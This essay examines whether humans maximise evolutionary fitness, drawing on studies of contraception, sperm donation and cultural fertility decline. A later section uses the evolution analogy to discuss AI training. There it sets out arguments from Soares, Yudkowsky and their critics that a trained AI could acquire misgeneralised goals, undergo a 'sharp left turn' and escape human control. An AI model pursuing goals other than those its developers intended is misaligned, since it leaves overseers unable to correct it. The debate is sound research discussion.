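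### Contraception and donation

Before contraception, people could reproduce without any single motive that covered the whole process. Sexual desire led to sex, sex often led to pregnancy, and parents usually grew attached to the baby once it arrived. Contraception lets couples satisfy their desire for each other without having a child, even one they would have loved, so the same motives now lead to fewer children.

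This explains how men can want sex as much after a vasectomy as before it, and how parents can love a child they tried to avoid having. It also fits Pérusse's finding that high-status men in Québec reported more sex but had no more children than other men.

Sperm donation produces children without the experiences that used to come with having them. Donating gives a man no lover, no pregnant partner and no baby to hold, so it does little to satisfy the motives that led earlier men to become fathers. That is why Pinker could treat the shortage of eager donors as an implication of evolutionary theory, and why the men who do donate mostly report other motives.

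### Is there an evolved desire for children?

Most people want children, and some infertile couples go through years of treatment to have one. Sexual desire and a tendency to love babies who already exist do not explain this wish, because couples with only those motives and reliable contraception would seldom try for a first child. Defenders of the adaptation-executer view must therefore explain where the wish for a child comes from.

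Finns call a strong longing for a baby "baby fever". The sociologist Anna Rotkirch studied Finnish women's written accounts of it in *All that she wants is a(nother) baby?* (2007). Some described a painful, almost physical longing that surprised them or conflicted with their plans. Women who write about baby fever are probably more likely than others to have had it, so their accounts can't show how common it is. But they suggest that the desire can be much stronger than a considered opinion that children would be nice to have. In a later Finnish survey, Rotkirch and her colleagues found that men also reported such longings, though less often than women.

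The psychologists Gary and Sandra Brase tested three explanations of the desire to have a child in *Emotional regulation of fertility decision making* (2012). People might learn the desire as part of a gender role, it might be a by-product of a general urge to nurture, or it might have evolved as an emotional signal that the time is right to have a child. The desire was related to how people felt about pleasant contact with babies (such as holding them), unpleasant contact (such as crying and dirty nappies), and what they would have to give up (such as money or a career). Gender roles and general nurturance explained the results poorly, and the Brases favoured the timing signal.

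These results are evidence of a real emotion with recognisable triggers, but they don't show that selection favoured it because it led people to conceive. Holding a baby could make someone long for one even if the pleasure of doing so evolved only to make people look after infants already born. Selection could have favoured the desire itself if ancestral women influenced when they gave birth, for example by avoiding sex or nursing for longer. Nobody knows how often such choices changed the number of children who survived.

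An evolved desire for children could vary in strength between people and periods, so the recent rise in voluntary childlessness does not rule it out. One possible reason for the rise is that people in small families now reach adulthood without having spent much time with a baby. This is only a guess, but researchers could test it by having a school randomly choose some teenagers to help in a nursery. If the guess is right, those teenagers should later want children more than their classmates do.

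Even a strong desire for children would not be a desire for reproductive fitness. People who began to long for children after holding a baby may be content with two, and they have little reason to want children they will never hold, such as those conceived from gametes they donate.

### Predictions that could fail

A long list of motives can explain almost any behaviour after the event. We can say that a man works late because he wants status, or goes home early because he loves his children. We can say that he donates sperm out of curiosity or kindness, or that he doesn't donate because the clinic lacked the right cues. The desire for children looks like a motive that was added to the list to fit the facts. Someone who began with sex and infant care might have added it only after seeing that people with contraception still have babies. Symons accuses his opponents of inventing ad hoc reasons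 why odd behaviour might be adaptive, but it is just as easy to invent ad hoc motives.

The remedy is to name the motive, the cue that arouses it and the expected behaviour before looking at the results. For example, a clinic could randomly assign suitable men to be told that its donors have an average of either five or twenty-five genetic children, while offering both groups the same pay, privacy and number of visits. To rule out a wish to help, it could also ask whether the men would do as much to help the same number of couples conceive with another man's sperm. If men wanted the larger number of children only when the children were genetically their own, and went to much more trouble to have them, that would count against the adaptation-executer view. If the number hardly mattered but an afternoon with a friend's baby made men keener to have and raise a child, that would support the view.

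Sexual desire provides another test. If it is a separate motive, learning that a partner can't conceive should not by itself end a person's interest in sex. Distress about infertility could end it, so the best cases are couples who already have all the children they want. It would be strong evidence against the view if such couples usually lost interest in sex after a vasectomy or the menopause, with their health and the rest of their relationship unchanged.

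A test could also disprove the explanation of the kibbutz findings. Researchers could compare siblings who grew up apart but know they are related with unrelated people who grew up together and know they are unrelated. If shared childhood is the cue, the unrelated people should find the thought of sex with each other more unpleasant, at least after allowing for the incest taboo. If people's aversion depended only on whether they knew they were related, the proposed mechanism would be wrong.

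Parents who take the wrong baby home from hospital would be an even better case. If attachment depends on years of contact with a child and not on the child's genes, these parents should love the child as their own, even if a test reveals the mistake ten years later. They might also want to know their genetic child. But if parents commonly lost their affection for the child they had raised and gave all their care to the other, this explanation of attachment would be hard to maintain.

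The view is much less specific about how many children people will have. Women in Niger have several times as many children as women in South Korea, though many people in both countries want sex, love babies and care about status. Contraception and child mortality account for part of the difference. But evolved motives alone don't explain why some couples think two children are enough while others want more. To predict that, we would also need to know what they learned from the people around them.

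## The second alternative: culture and learning

Growing up, people learn largely from others how many children it is normal to have. But those who prefer small families have fewer children to pass the preference on to, so we might expect it to die out.

### How a preference for small families can spread

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson argued that a preference that lowers fertility can spread if the people who hold it have enough influence over other people's children. Genes pass from parents to children, but people also learn preferences from teachers, friends and strangers.

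Suppose that 20 of every 100 couples want small families and have two children each, while the other 80 have four each. Of the 360 children, only 40 (11%) come from small families. If every child copied their parents, the share of people who want small families would fall from 20% to 11% in one generation.

Now suppose that half the children in each group copy a teacher instead, and that 60% of teachers want small families because people who put off having children can stay in education longer. Then 20 children learn the preference from their parents and 108 (60% of 180) learn it from teachers, for a total of 128 out of 360, or 36%. The preference has spread even though the people who hold it have half as many children as everyone else.

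The preference spreads because these teachers are more likely than other adults to want small families. If only 20% of them did, like other adults, the share in the next generation would fall to 16%. With 60%, the preference spreads as long as more than about 18% of children copy their teachers.

Selection could still have favoured the habit of copying successful people. A young hunter may not know whether the best hunter owes his success to his arrows, his patience or his choice of ground, so it makes sense to copy all three. A schoolgirl who admires her teacher may likewise copy the teacher's late marriage along with her hard work. People also adopt ideas that are useful, easy to remember or already widely held, and none of this learning requires anyone to want imitators or descendants.

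### Hearing less from relatives

*Influences on Communication about Reproduction* (Newson, Postmes and colleagues, 2006) tests a different explanation, the "kin influence hypothesis". Relatives have a genetic interest in one another's reproduction, so they should encourage it slightly more than friends and colleagues do. When people leave home for school and work, they hear less from relatives, and the customs that favour large families weaken.

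Selection could have favoured women who let other people influence their decisions about having children, even though these decisions are so important to fitness. Newson and colleagues point out that human mothers depend on help because they typically give birth every 2.5 to 3.5 years, compared with every four to five years for chimpanzees. A woman who ignored her group's view of when to have a baby might have lost its help. As long as the group included many relatives, its advice would usually have been good for her fitness too.

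In their experiment, 379 women read about Nicola, who has no children and asks an older woman, Barbara, whether she should have a baby. Barbara was Nicola's mother in half the scenarios and her friend in the rest. Nicola was in her early twenties or early thirties, and she either had a happy marriage and a good career, was bringing up two stepsons, had a dying husband, or was single and wanted to raise a child alone. Each participant read one of the 16 combinations, wrote Barbara's reply and then said what she herself thought Nicola should do.

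The researchers predicted that women playing the mother would favour pregnancy more than those playing the friend when Nicola had a partner to help her, and less when she would have to raise the child alone. When Nicola's husband was dying, women who played the mother had about 70% lower odds of favouring pregnancy than those who played the friend. When he was healthy, their odds were about twice as high, but this difference was not statistically significant.

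The clearer half of the result therefore concerns mothers discouraging a birth. A woman who imagines being Nicola's mother may worry more about Nicola coping alone, whether or not she cares about grandchildren. The effect also appeared only in participants' own opinions. Playing the mother made no significant difference to the advice they wrote for Barbara, although the hypothesis is about what people tell one another.

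The participants' shared culture had a much larger effect. The odds that Barbara said yes in her reply were about a tenth as high for the single woman as for the woman with the dying husband, though both would be raising a child alone. Whether Barbara was a mother or a friend made no detectable difference in these two stories.

Newson and colleagues also used a mathematical model to show how a small bias could add up over generations. Suppose each young person learns from a parent and an unrelated adult, and parents lean towards large families as strongly as other adults lean against them. If we ignore differences in how many children people have, the share of people who favour large families eventually equals the parents' share of the influence, so it settles at 90% if parents have 90% of the influence and at 30% if they have 30%.

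But the change can be slow. Suppose adults who hold one norm but lean towards the other teach the other a tenth of the time. If parents' influence drops from 90% to 30%, the share of people who favour large families falls only to 84% after one generation and about 65% after five. Birth rates in many countries have halved far faster than that. To explain such rapid declines, the bias would have to be much stronger, or adults would have to change their minds as well.

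There is some evidence that relatives influence whether women have children. Mathews and Sear found that British women with more relatives in their close social network were more likely to have a first child, at all ages. However, relatives may encourage births by offering childcare, as Turke suggested in 1989, rather than through what they say. Women who want children may also choose to stay close to their families.

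### Educated neighbours in rural Poland

Differences between neighbouring villages provide a more direct test of social influence. *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues, 2014) reports on 1,995 women in 21 villages and one town in a farming area of Poland. The communities shared a religion and an ethnic background and were at a similar stage of economic development. Women aged 45 and over had 3.81 children on average, compared with 2.16 nationally for women born in 1949.

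Women with more education than their neighbours had fewer children, as in most countries. An increase of one standard deviation in a woman's own education was associated with 13% fewer children. But an increase of one standard deviation in her community's average education was associated with 18% fewer, after allowing for her own education and for local wealth, farming, population density and involvement in the market economy. The model predicted 1.64 children for women in the most educated community and 3.25 for women in the least educated. These figures include women who had not finished having children.

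One economic explanation is that educated parents compete harder to give their children an advantage when they live near other educated parents. If so, living in an educated community should have reduced fertility most among educated women, but Colleran and colleagues found no sign of this. Women without a university-level education had fewer children where more of their neighbours had one, and they also had more educated friends and contacts. This fits Boyd and Richerson's account, although the women could have been copying the most common behaviour around them rather than the most prestigious.

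The study gives less support to the kin influence hypothesis. Women in more educated communities did not have a smaller proportion of relatives among their close contacts. Losing contact with relatives is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between these villages, though it might have contributed to the decline in Polish fertility over the past century.

The researchers did not assign women to villages, and 22 communities is a small sample. The more educated communities may have had better jobs for women or easier access to contraception, which would reduce births among less educated women even if women did not copy one another.

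### Television serials in Brazil

In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), the economists Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea studied the effect of television on births in Brazil. From 1965 the network Rede Globo broadcast very popular serials about families much smaller than those of most viewers. Of the leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one. The network's signal reached different areas in different years, so the economists could compare changes in births in areas that had just begun to receive it with changes elsewhere, which makes it easier to separate cause from effect.

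Women in areas with the signal were about half a percentage point less likely to give birth in a given year, a reduction of about 5%. This is roughly the difference associated with an extra year and a half of schooling. The effect was strongest among poorer women and women in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that many stopped having children sooner.

Globo may have expanded first into places that were already changing, but other results suggest that the serials themselves affected births. Parents in areas with the signal were more likely to name their babies after characters in that year's serials. The arrival of a rival network that relied on imported programmes had no similar effect on births.

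The serials account for only a small part of Brazil's fertility decline. Women had about six children on average in 1960 and fewer than three by the 1990s, whereas a 5% reduction would lower an average of six to only 5.7. Still, the study suggests that people can pick up a preference for small families from fictional characters, without inheriting it genetically.

More recent evidence on social influence is less direct. In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (2025), the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine review the research and conclude that short-term changes in incomes and prices cannot explain the widespread decline in fertility. They attribute it to "shifting priorities", as parenthood has become less important in adult life, probably because of changing norms and new opportunities. The 2026 survey in which young childless Americans valued careers and relationships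 far above children fits this explanation, as does the large difference in voluntary childlessness between Louisiana and California. But neither finding shows that people influenced one another. California could offer better alternatives to parenthood, or people who want no children could be moving there.

### When people stop wanting what raises fitness

These studies do not explain why people's wants diverged from fitness in modern societies in particular. In *From fitness to utility*, the philosopher Sterelny argues that the way people acquire values has changed. In small traditional societies, children learned mainly from their parents and from adults who thought much as their parents did. A value that led people to have few surviving children would therefore have been passed on to few young people. Communities with harmful customs may also have died out or lost ground to others, though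 Sterelny acknowledges that the importance of this process is controversial.

In large societies, children learn from many people whose values differ from their parents'. There are also fewer separate societies, each with a wider mix of customs, so competition between societies does less to remove harmful customs. People remain good at achieving their goals, but those goals are less closely tied to reproduction.

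According to Sterelny, individuals cannot easily correct values that reduce their fitness, because experience does not reveal them as it reveals false beliefs. A farmer who plants at the wrong time loses the crop and can try another date next year. But a couple who want one child and have one may leave fewer descendants than their neighbours without experiencing anything that shows their preference reduced their fitness.

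This account convincingly explains why people don't return to fitness as a goal by trial and error, but it describes the past less well. Sterelny treats people in small societies as approximate fitness maximisers, yet the Ache spaced their births much more widely than would have been best for their fitness. But his argument requires only that values were once more closely linked to fitness than they are now.

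Sterelny also warns that a preference explains little unless we can say independently where it came from. Saying that Polish women have two children because they prefer two merely redescribes their behaviour. The copying models explain more because they predict who will acquire the preference and from whom.

### Values that form within a lifetime

People also form values through their own experiences. On one view, selection shaped which things the brain finds rewarding, such as sweetness, warmth and approval, and how people learn from those rewards, but it did not supply adult values directly. A reward strengthens whatever a person was doing and thinking about when it came. For example, one girl enjoys looking after her baby brother and is praised for it, while her sister enjoys playing the violin and is praised for that. Years later, the first may care deeply about having a family and the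 second about music, even when nobody praises them.

El Mouden and her colleagues said that people can choose how to satisfy their desires but cannot choose different ones, which seems too strong. Sterelny gave up sugar in tea and coffee for his health and eventually lost his taste for it, and he notes that people who give up meat on moral grounds often come to find it disgusting.

This view also suggests why people seldom value fitness itself. To learn to value something, a person needs an idea of it and a rewarding experience of pursuing it. Ancestral people could meet both conditions for their children and family line, but not for copies of their genes.

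The view's weakness is that we can invent a rewarding childhood experience to explain almost any adult value. To test it, researchers would have to record children's experiences and then predict what the children will value as adults. They would also need to allow for inherited differences, because a girl who already likes babies may spend more time with them.

### Counting ideas as well as genes

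Some defenders of maximisation reply that it is a mistake to count only genes. People also pass on skills, beliefs and customs, and a teacher without children may influence hundreds of pupils. They suggest that people may maximise the combined total of genes and ideas they pass on.

To assess this, we need a way to measure the success of an idea. The philosophers Ramsey and De Block, in *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, defend the concept of cultural fitness, but not the claim that people maximise it. They would count the people who adopt an idea, not the copies of it. A designer who saves a T-shirt drawing on three computers has not made the design three times as successful, just as a foxglove with more flowers is still one plant. Researchers would normally measure the share of the population that holds the idea after a set time.

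How many people hold an idea depends on how readily they adopt it and how long they keep it. Suppose 50% of the people who hear one idea adopt it, but only 40% of those adopters still hold it a year later. That leaves 20 holders for every 100 people who heard it. If 30% adopt another idea and 90% of them still hold it a year later, that leaves 27, so more people end up holding the less catchy idea.

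Ramsey and De Block also quote the biologist David Sloan Wilson's warning that calling a tune culturally fit only because it is common does not explain why it spread. Researchers must therefore predict an idea's success from something else, such as how easy it is to learn or who already holds it.

These methods could measure how well a preference for small families spreads, but the combined proposal needs a score for each person. A woman who has five children and passes her ideas to nobody would score 5 × 1/2 = 2.5. A childless woman with 40 pupils who adopt her ideas would score 0.4 if each pupil counts for 0.01, or 4 if each counts for 0.1. Biology provides no basis for choosing this weight. An analyst who can choose it separately for each person can describe both women as maximisers, so the proposal would exclude almost nothing.

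People also inherit their genes only once but can change their ideas throughout their lives. A woman might grow up wanting five children, read a book that convinces her to have none, and recommend the book to her friends. If her goal was to spread her ideas, it is unclear whether that meant the old idea or the new one. Someone whose goal was to spread her existing ideas would try not to be persuaded by other people's, but people often welcome a good argument or a new fashion.

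If defenders fix the weights and the list of ideas in advance, the proposal excludes some behaviour, but then much the same evidence counts against it as against the fitness model. Donating sperm takes a few hours a week and doesn't stop a man from teaching, writing or raising a family. It adds to his genetic score and barely affects his cultural one, so a man maximising the total should be keen to donate. A defender could say that children count only if they inherit both the man's genes and his values. That would explain why he is reluctant to donate, but so would the simpler idea that he wants to bring up his own children.

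The proposal doesn't explain the choice of many voluntarily childless people any better. If they gave up children to spread their ideas, they should care a great deal about who will carry those ideas on. But few of the older childless people in Pew's survey often worried about this.

### What culture adds to evolved motives

In both the cultural view and the evolved-motives view, fitness is not people's fixed goal, but the two views differ on what would change people's behaviour. If men don't donate sperm because donating gives them no lover and no baby to hold, a change in public opinion should make little difference. If they don't donate because nobody they admire does, a popular television serial whose hero is a likeable sperm donor should lead more men to apply. Researchers could broadcast the serial in some areas before others and compare applications, much as La Ferrara and her colleagues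 compared births.

The evolved-motives view of voluntary childlessness focuses on contraception, contact with babies and the feelings babies arouse. The cultural view predicts that people will also want fewer children when those around them do, even if none of these changes. Universities that assign roommates at random could test this by asking new students how many children they want and asking again some years later. If students whose roommates wanted no children became less keen on having children than other students did, that would be good evidence of social influence.

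The two views are often compatible. People may have evolved to seek respect and to copy those who have it, while their culture determines whether a mother of six or a childless surgeon gets more respect. The television hero might persuade men to donate by making donation a way to win approval, which people plausibly evolved to want.

Theorists disagree mainly about how far evolved motives limit what people will learn. Newson and colleagues cite Tooby and Cosmides among those who expect such limits on the grounds that selection would have favoured people who resisted customs that reduced their reproduction. But this resistance could have evolved only against customs that ancestral people encountered. They may have been quick to reject a demand to abandon a healthy baby, but they never encountered schooling that lasts until age thirty, so they could not have evolved resistance to it.

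## Thought experiments and the comparison with trained AI systems

Long schooling and contraception have weakened the link between what people want and how many descendants they leave. Thought experiments can remove that link entirely by imagining new inventions. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, used several such thought experiments to argue that people do not maximise inclusive fitness. He used the human case mainly to warn about what training might do to machines.

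He defends two claims. The modest one is that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value, as when a couple would rather travel than have a third child. The stronger one is that an AI that valued goodness only in the way people value fitness would bring about a poor future. The stronger claim also depends on how AI systems acquire goals, so a reader can reject it and still accept the modest one. The modest claim alone contradicts the fitness model, which allows for mistakes but not for other ultimate goals.

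### What people would give up

Soares imagines a surgeon who offers to replace someone's enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a mechanism that works out where it is safe to live and where food is plentiful. The enjoyment presumably evolved to do this job, but the mechanism would do it better because it could look further ahead. The surgeon would also compensate exactly for any loss of attractiveness to partners. A fitness maximiser should accept the offer. Soares would refuse, and he doubts that people who share his reaction are calculating how many children, nieces and nephews the operation would bring them.

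He also offers to kill the reader and use the same atoms to build something that only spreads the reader's genes. A fitness maximiser would accept, but most people would be horrified.

Soares's most useful question is whether parents care that their children have genomes, because it separates genes from the rest of family life. He and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published a better version of it in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a treatment that replaces all of a person's DNA with other molecular machinery, prevents every illness and lengthens healthy life without changing the person's character. They think many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it once it had proved safe. But children treated before having children of their own would pass on none of their parents'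 genes, so a parent whose goal was fitness would think the treatment as bad as sterilisation.

Not everyone answers as Soares expects. One father told him that he certainly cared about his children's genomes and would consider giving up the enjoyment of sights for ten more children with his wife, provided they had a good start in life. But he would be bringing up those children with someone he loves. To find out whether he wants fitness, we would have to offer him ten children he would never meet, born to strangers.

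Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a few people may really care about spreading their genes. They suspect that others just want to beat the competition and would compete as hard over children without DNA if such children became common.

### Whether the answers can be trusted

Some readers objected that we can't discover what a mind is optimising by asking what it would do in imaginary situations. People who say they would give up art or die to spread their genes will seem strange, and may lose friends and partners, so a fitness maximiser would deny being willing to do so, even if it were true. Private reflection might not help either, if people deceive themselves as Alexander supposed.

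The objection is right that a refusal tells us little. Suppose the fitness model predicts that 90% of people will refuse the surgery, and a rival theory predicts 95%. Each refusal then favours the rival by a ratio of only 95 to 90. Refusals don't support the fitness model either, since people with almost any goal have reason to say what others find acceptable. But the objection explains only what people say. Someone secretly trying to maximise their fitness should still take a real opportunity to have more children if other people need never hear about it, and most men ignore sperm banks even where donors can stay anonymous.

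### Tekofsky's imperfect maximisers

Shoshannah Tekofsky argued against Soares in an essay now called *Deprecated*, whose full title adds that some humans are fitness maximisers. She thinks the surgeon puts people off because brain surgery is frightening and the benefit is vague. In her version, one pill makes the healthiest foods taste best and another makes healthy surroundings enjoyable. She expects most people to take at least one. A less tempting pill would reveal any illness in a possible partner that could affect the couple's children, but remove the enjoyment of frivolous sights and sounds. She thinks refusing it might improve fitness, because these pleasures help people cope with stress. She also imagines a genie who has found someone's perfect partner, but the partner will die if ever exposed to fine art. She claims the vast majority of single people would still want to meet this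 partner.

Tekofsky has a point about the surgeon, but her cases offer people health and love as well as descendants. One reader said he would take the food pill to lose weight and live longer, and that he had not even thought about having more children.

She also describes people who consider the number and quality of their future children in every major decision. They choose partners for their health and parenting, and turn down careers that would leave no room for a family. She thought that they were real maximisers, though not very good ones, and that selection would soon make them the majority. Her own first pregnancy made her feel part of an organism that spans generations, with her needs secondary to those of her family line.

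A commenter replied that a fitness maximiser would have felt much the same before the pregnancy. She would already have cared in this way about her cousins, with a weight of 1/8, and their children, with a weight of 1/16. A change that comes with pregnancy looks more like a mother's attachment to her child.

Tekofsky had also mentioned a fertility doctor who secretly used his own sperm. The pseudonymous writer gwern answered that none of the doctors he had read about seemed to have spent any money on having more offspring. With a few million dollars, such a doctor could have paid for a dozen surrogate births, which would have added 6 to his inclusive fitness (12 × 1/2). Incompetence can't explain why he didn't, because he only had to pay. Tekofsky had assumed that surrogacy was mostly illegal, as she believed it was in Europe, and learned that some American states allow it.

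She then marked the essay as deprecated and withdrew its conclusion, explaining that she had used "optimiser" in its everyday sense. A student who studies all day but keeps one evening a week for her partner is optimising for grades in that sense, but not in the strict sense, because she also wants something else.

The strict sense still allows for mistakes and lack of money, but not for people who know how to have more descendants and have the means, but prefer to do something else. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky that helped to change Tekofsky's mind, describes how real maximisers would behave. They would not bother with sex if it involved contraception, and grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they themselves became a net drain on the family's resources.

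Tekofsky's correction is mainly about a word, and what she reported about people may still be true. Some people organise their lives around having children, and a theory of human motives has to account for them.

### What the history of selection leaves open

Parents who welcomed the DNA treatment would fail at fitness only if fitness means copying DNA. So far, people who passed on their DNA have also passed on the information in it, and their family lines have lasted. The history of selection therefore fits the rules "copy genes", "copy the information, in whatever material" and "persist" equally well. The rules have different implications only in cases that have never arisen under selection.

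| Case | Copy genes | Copy the information in any material | Persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man has ten children through a sperm bank | Success | Success | Success |
| A couple's children replace their DNA with machinery that stores the same sequences | Failure | Success | Success |
| A woman has no children but lives for a thousand years | Failure | Failure | Success |

More research on the past would not settle which rule is right. Soares grants that evolution cannot want one outcome over another. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, a 2024 post, adds that selection produced bacteria and trees as well as people, so its apparent target depends on how much weight we give to each kind of organism.

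This is a serious problem for anyone who says people have betrayed evolution's purpose, but it hardly affects the fitness model, because its proponents specified inclusive fitness. A defender can replace inclusive fitness with information or persistence, but would then be defending a different model. The change would not help with sperm donation, because a man who wanted to copy the information in his genes should also be eager to donate.

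Katja Grace, who also works on the risks of AI, adopted the broadest standard in 2023. She argued that selection in its truest sense favours whatever comes into existence, lasts and gets copied, including genes, ideas and rocks. She thinks people are plausibly doing astonishingly well by that standard, even though they don't have families of fifty, because humanity may spread to other stars if it does not destroy itself first.

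gwern replied that this was just an appeal to the good of the group under another name. Selection favours genes that do better than their rivals, and it can go on favouring them while they drive the whole population to extinction. The Price equation has no term that rewards the total amount of life.

A commenter on Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* gives the example of a gene that slightly helps its carriers but slightly harms everyone in the species. Suppose non-carriers average 1.2 offspring when the gene is rare and 0.8 when nearly every other organism has it, while carriers always average 10% more than non-carriers. The gene spreads, like the selfish type that displaced the altruists. Once every organism has it, they average 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 offspring, and the population shrinks by 12% a generation.

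Cannell points to the number of people alive, which he puts at more than 10,000 times that expected for a typical great ape species. He also notes that no earlier intelligent species left ruins after becoming too clever to reproduce. These are good reasons to call humanity a successful species, but they are not evidence about what individuals pursue. Fitness is relative, so a population can grow without anyone's genes becoming a larger share of the total. Wanting to survive and spread is also useful for almost any goal, so it does not show that existence is people's ultimate goal.

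### From people to trained networks

Developers train a neural network by making many small changes to its internal settings, each intended to improve its score on some task. Natural selection favoured whatever raised fitness, yet it produced people who want things other than fitness. Soares fears that an AI trained on human values could likewise end up with goals that match ours only in conditions like those of its training. With more power and new options, it might find its own equivalent of contraception. He adds that the best outcome by one standard is often far from the best by another, so a small difference in goals could lead to a large difference in results.

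One critic thinks this argument proves too much. He imagines a copy of himself who differs only in valuing coffee, at $40 a month, and doubts that this difference would put the two of them seriously at odds if either became powerful. His example is reassuring only if an AI would share nearly all our other values, as the copy shares his. People's desires overlap with fitness much less than the copy's values overlap with the critic's.

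Soares and others also use human evolution to argue for a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) objects that evolution and training act on different things. Evolution can change how brains learn and what they find rewarding, but people form their values during their own lives. Pope says that each generation of animals learns a great deal, and all of it is lost when they die. Training, by contrast, changes the network's own cognition. Pope adds that ancestral people had no concept of inclusive fitness to form values around, whereas AI systems will presumably have a concept of human values during training.

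One reply is that a network doesn't store its values in a separate part that training can adjust. Training reinforces whatever improves the score, so, like natural selection, it may produce goals without regard to what they are. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit objects that part of Pope's post is misleading about evolutionary history.

Others reply that "no evidence" is too strong. If people had turned out to care only about fitness, that would have been evidence that training can give an AI a chosen goal, so the fact that they don't must be at least weak evidence against it. This is correct, but the strength of that evidence depends on how closely training resembles selection. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two differ, and see the differences as a reason to expect less kindness from AI systems. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*,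 another page of their supplement, they argue that love and friendship evolved in people because of conditions absent from AI training, such as having to find mates and cooperate in bands of hunter-gatherers.

Kaj Sotala rejects the idea that selection trained people on a single target. In England, selection favoured pale peppered moths, then dark ones when soot blackened the cities, then pale ones again when the air cleared. Fitness measured how strongly selection favoured each colour, but the moths were not evolving towards fitness as such. Selection also gave people particular tendencies that they still have, such as caring for their children. Sotala thinks that training an AI to care about human values is more like selecting people to care about their children, which worked, than like selecting them for fitness. He also doubts that contraception suddenly cut the link between sex and children,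 since foragers could already let unwanted babies die.

gwern answered that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception because the mother has already gone through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. He also asked why his readers went on reading instead of donating sperm. Some donors have hundreds of children, and he reckoned that readers were passing up more than 10,000% extra fitness for less effort than they had probably put into some video games. His figure fits the most prolific donors, whereas the average applicant can expect about one child at best. Sotala replied that no sperm banks existed when human desires evolved, which is enough to explain why men don't flock to them.

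Neither of them thinks that people pursue fitness, but they disagree about what would count as a failure of training. People have kept the habits that used to spread their genes, yet often no longer have many children. This is encouraging if developers want an AI to have a particular habit, such as caring for those who depend on it, but discouraging if they want the results that the habit usually brings.

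### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares made the comparison with evolution central to their book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), its thesis is that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI if anyone builds it. In the supplement, they answer readers who think people's love of children shows that selection succeeded. They point out that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children, and that people compete much harder for promotions than for chances to donate sperm or eggs. Technology keeps giving people new ways to get what they like without spreading their genes. If AI systems care about friendliness only as much as people care about genetic fitness, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the systems to eventually invent something that is to friendliness what birth control is to reproduction.

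One critic of the book proposed selective breeding as a better comparison than natural selection. A dog breeder chooses which dogs mate in order to get particular traits, much as developers choose what to reward. Selective breeding therefore allows more control over the result than natural selection does. But breeders still have to judge dogs by their behaviour, and a dog that is gentle in the kennel may not be gentle with a toddler.

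Other readers, like Pope, argue that an AI already has a concept of human values, and that training could attach a goal to it. Defenders of the book reply that an AI could know what its makers want without wanting it too. People now understand natural selection, but few want more descendants as a result. However, people learned about fitness only after selection had shaped their desires, whereas an AI could have the concept of human values while training is still shaping its goals. We therefore can't infer from the human example whether training would use that concept.

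### Facts about people and facts about training

Soares's modest claim depends on facts about people, and real choices are better evidence for it than hypothetical ones. If doctors offered a treatment like the DNA replacement, we could count how many parents accepted it.

His stronger claim also depends on facts about training, which evidence about people cannot establish. A network might still learn the wrong goal even if every man wanted to donate sperm, and it might learn the right one even if nobody cared about having descendants.

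Researchers can study this directly, as in an experiment that trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse kept going to the top right corner. Its training fitted both "find the cheese" and "go to the top right", just as human history fits both "copy genes" and "copy the information". One critic of the evolutionary comparison finds the mouse's consistency reassuring, because it kept doing exactly what training had reinforced. But the researchers could not have predicted from its perfect training record that it would miss the cheese.

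## Philosophical arguments: is an evolved function a person's goal?

Even if selection shaped human desires because they helped people spread their genes, it doesn't follow that people are ultimately trying to spread their genes, knowingly or not. That inference confuses a desire's evolved function with its content, which is what the person wants. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's account of biological function helps to separate the two.

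### What a desire is for and what it is about

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan defines a trait's function as, roughly, whatever earlier copies of the trait did that explains why it still exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept ancestors alive, so pumping is the heart's function. A trait can have a function it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, although almost all of them fail to.

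Desires have functions too. A taste for sugar led people's ancestors to eat ripe fruit, which gave them energy and helped them survive and have children. Each of these effects helps explain why the taste exists. But the content of a desire is what would satisfy it. A girl who wants a sweet gets what she wants when she eats one, whether or not she ever has children.

A defender of the fitness model could reply that Millikan also uses history to explain the content of desires. She holds that one function of a desire is to help bring about the thing desired. If selection favoured the taste for sugar because it helped our ancestors get sugar, gain energy and leave descendants, the defender could argue that the taste is really a desire for descendants.

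But we could say the same of every evolved desire. Hunger, thirst, fear of snakes and love of a baby would all have the same content, and we could no longer explain why a thirsty woman drinks instead of running away. To explain what she does, we need to refer to the particular result that each desire helps to produce, such as drinking, eating or escaping. So even a theory that bases content on selection gives us no reason to think that people's desires are about fitness.

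A desire can also be about fitness without having evolved to promote it. A man might read a book on evolution and decide to leave as many descendants as he can. He would have fitness as a goal, but selection would not have favoured that desire in his ancestors, because they did not know about genes.

### Alexander on happiness

Alexander made the strongest case for treating fitness as the end that all other ends serve. *Evolutionary Ethics and Mate Selection* (Muus, 2024) quotes his 1978 claim that an individual's happiness is an end "only in the sense that it is achieved by acts leading to reproduction". In *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), Alexander adds that the explanation runs only one way, since reproduction did not evolve because it gave people pleasure. He complains that moral philosophers treat pleasure and reproduction as causes of the same kind.

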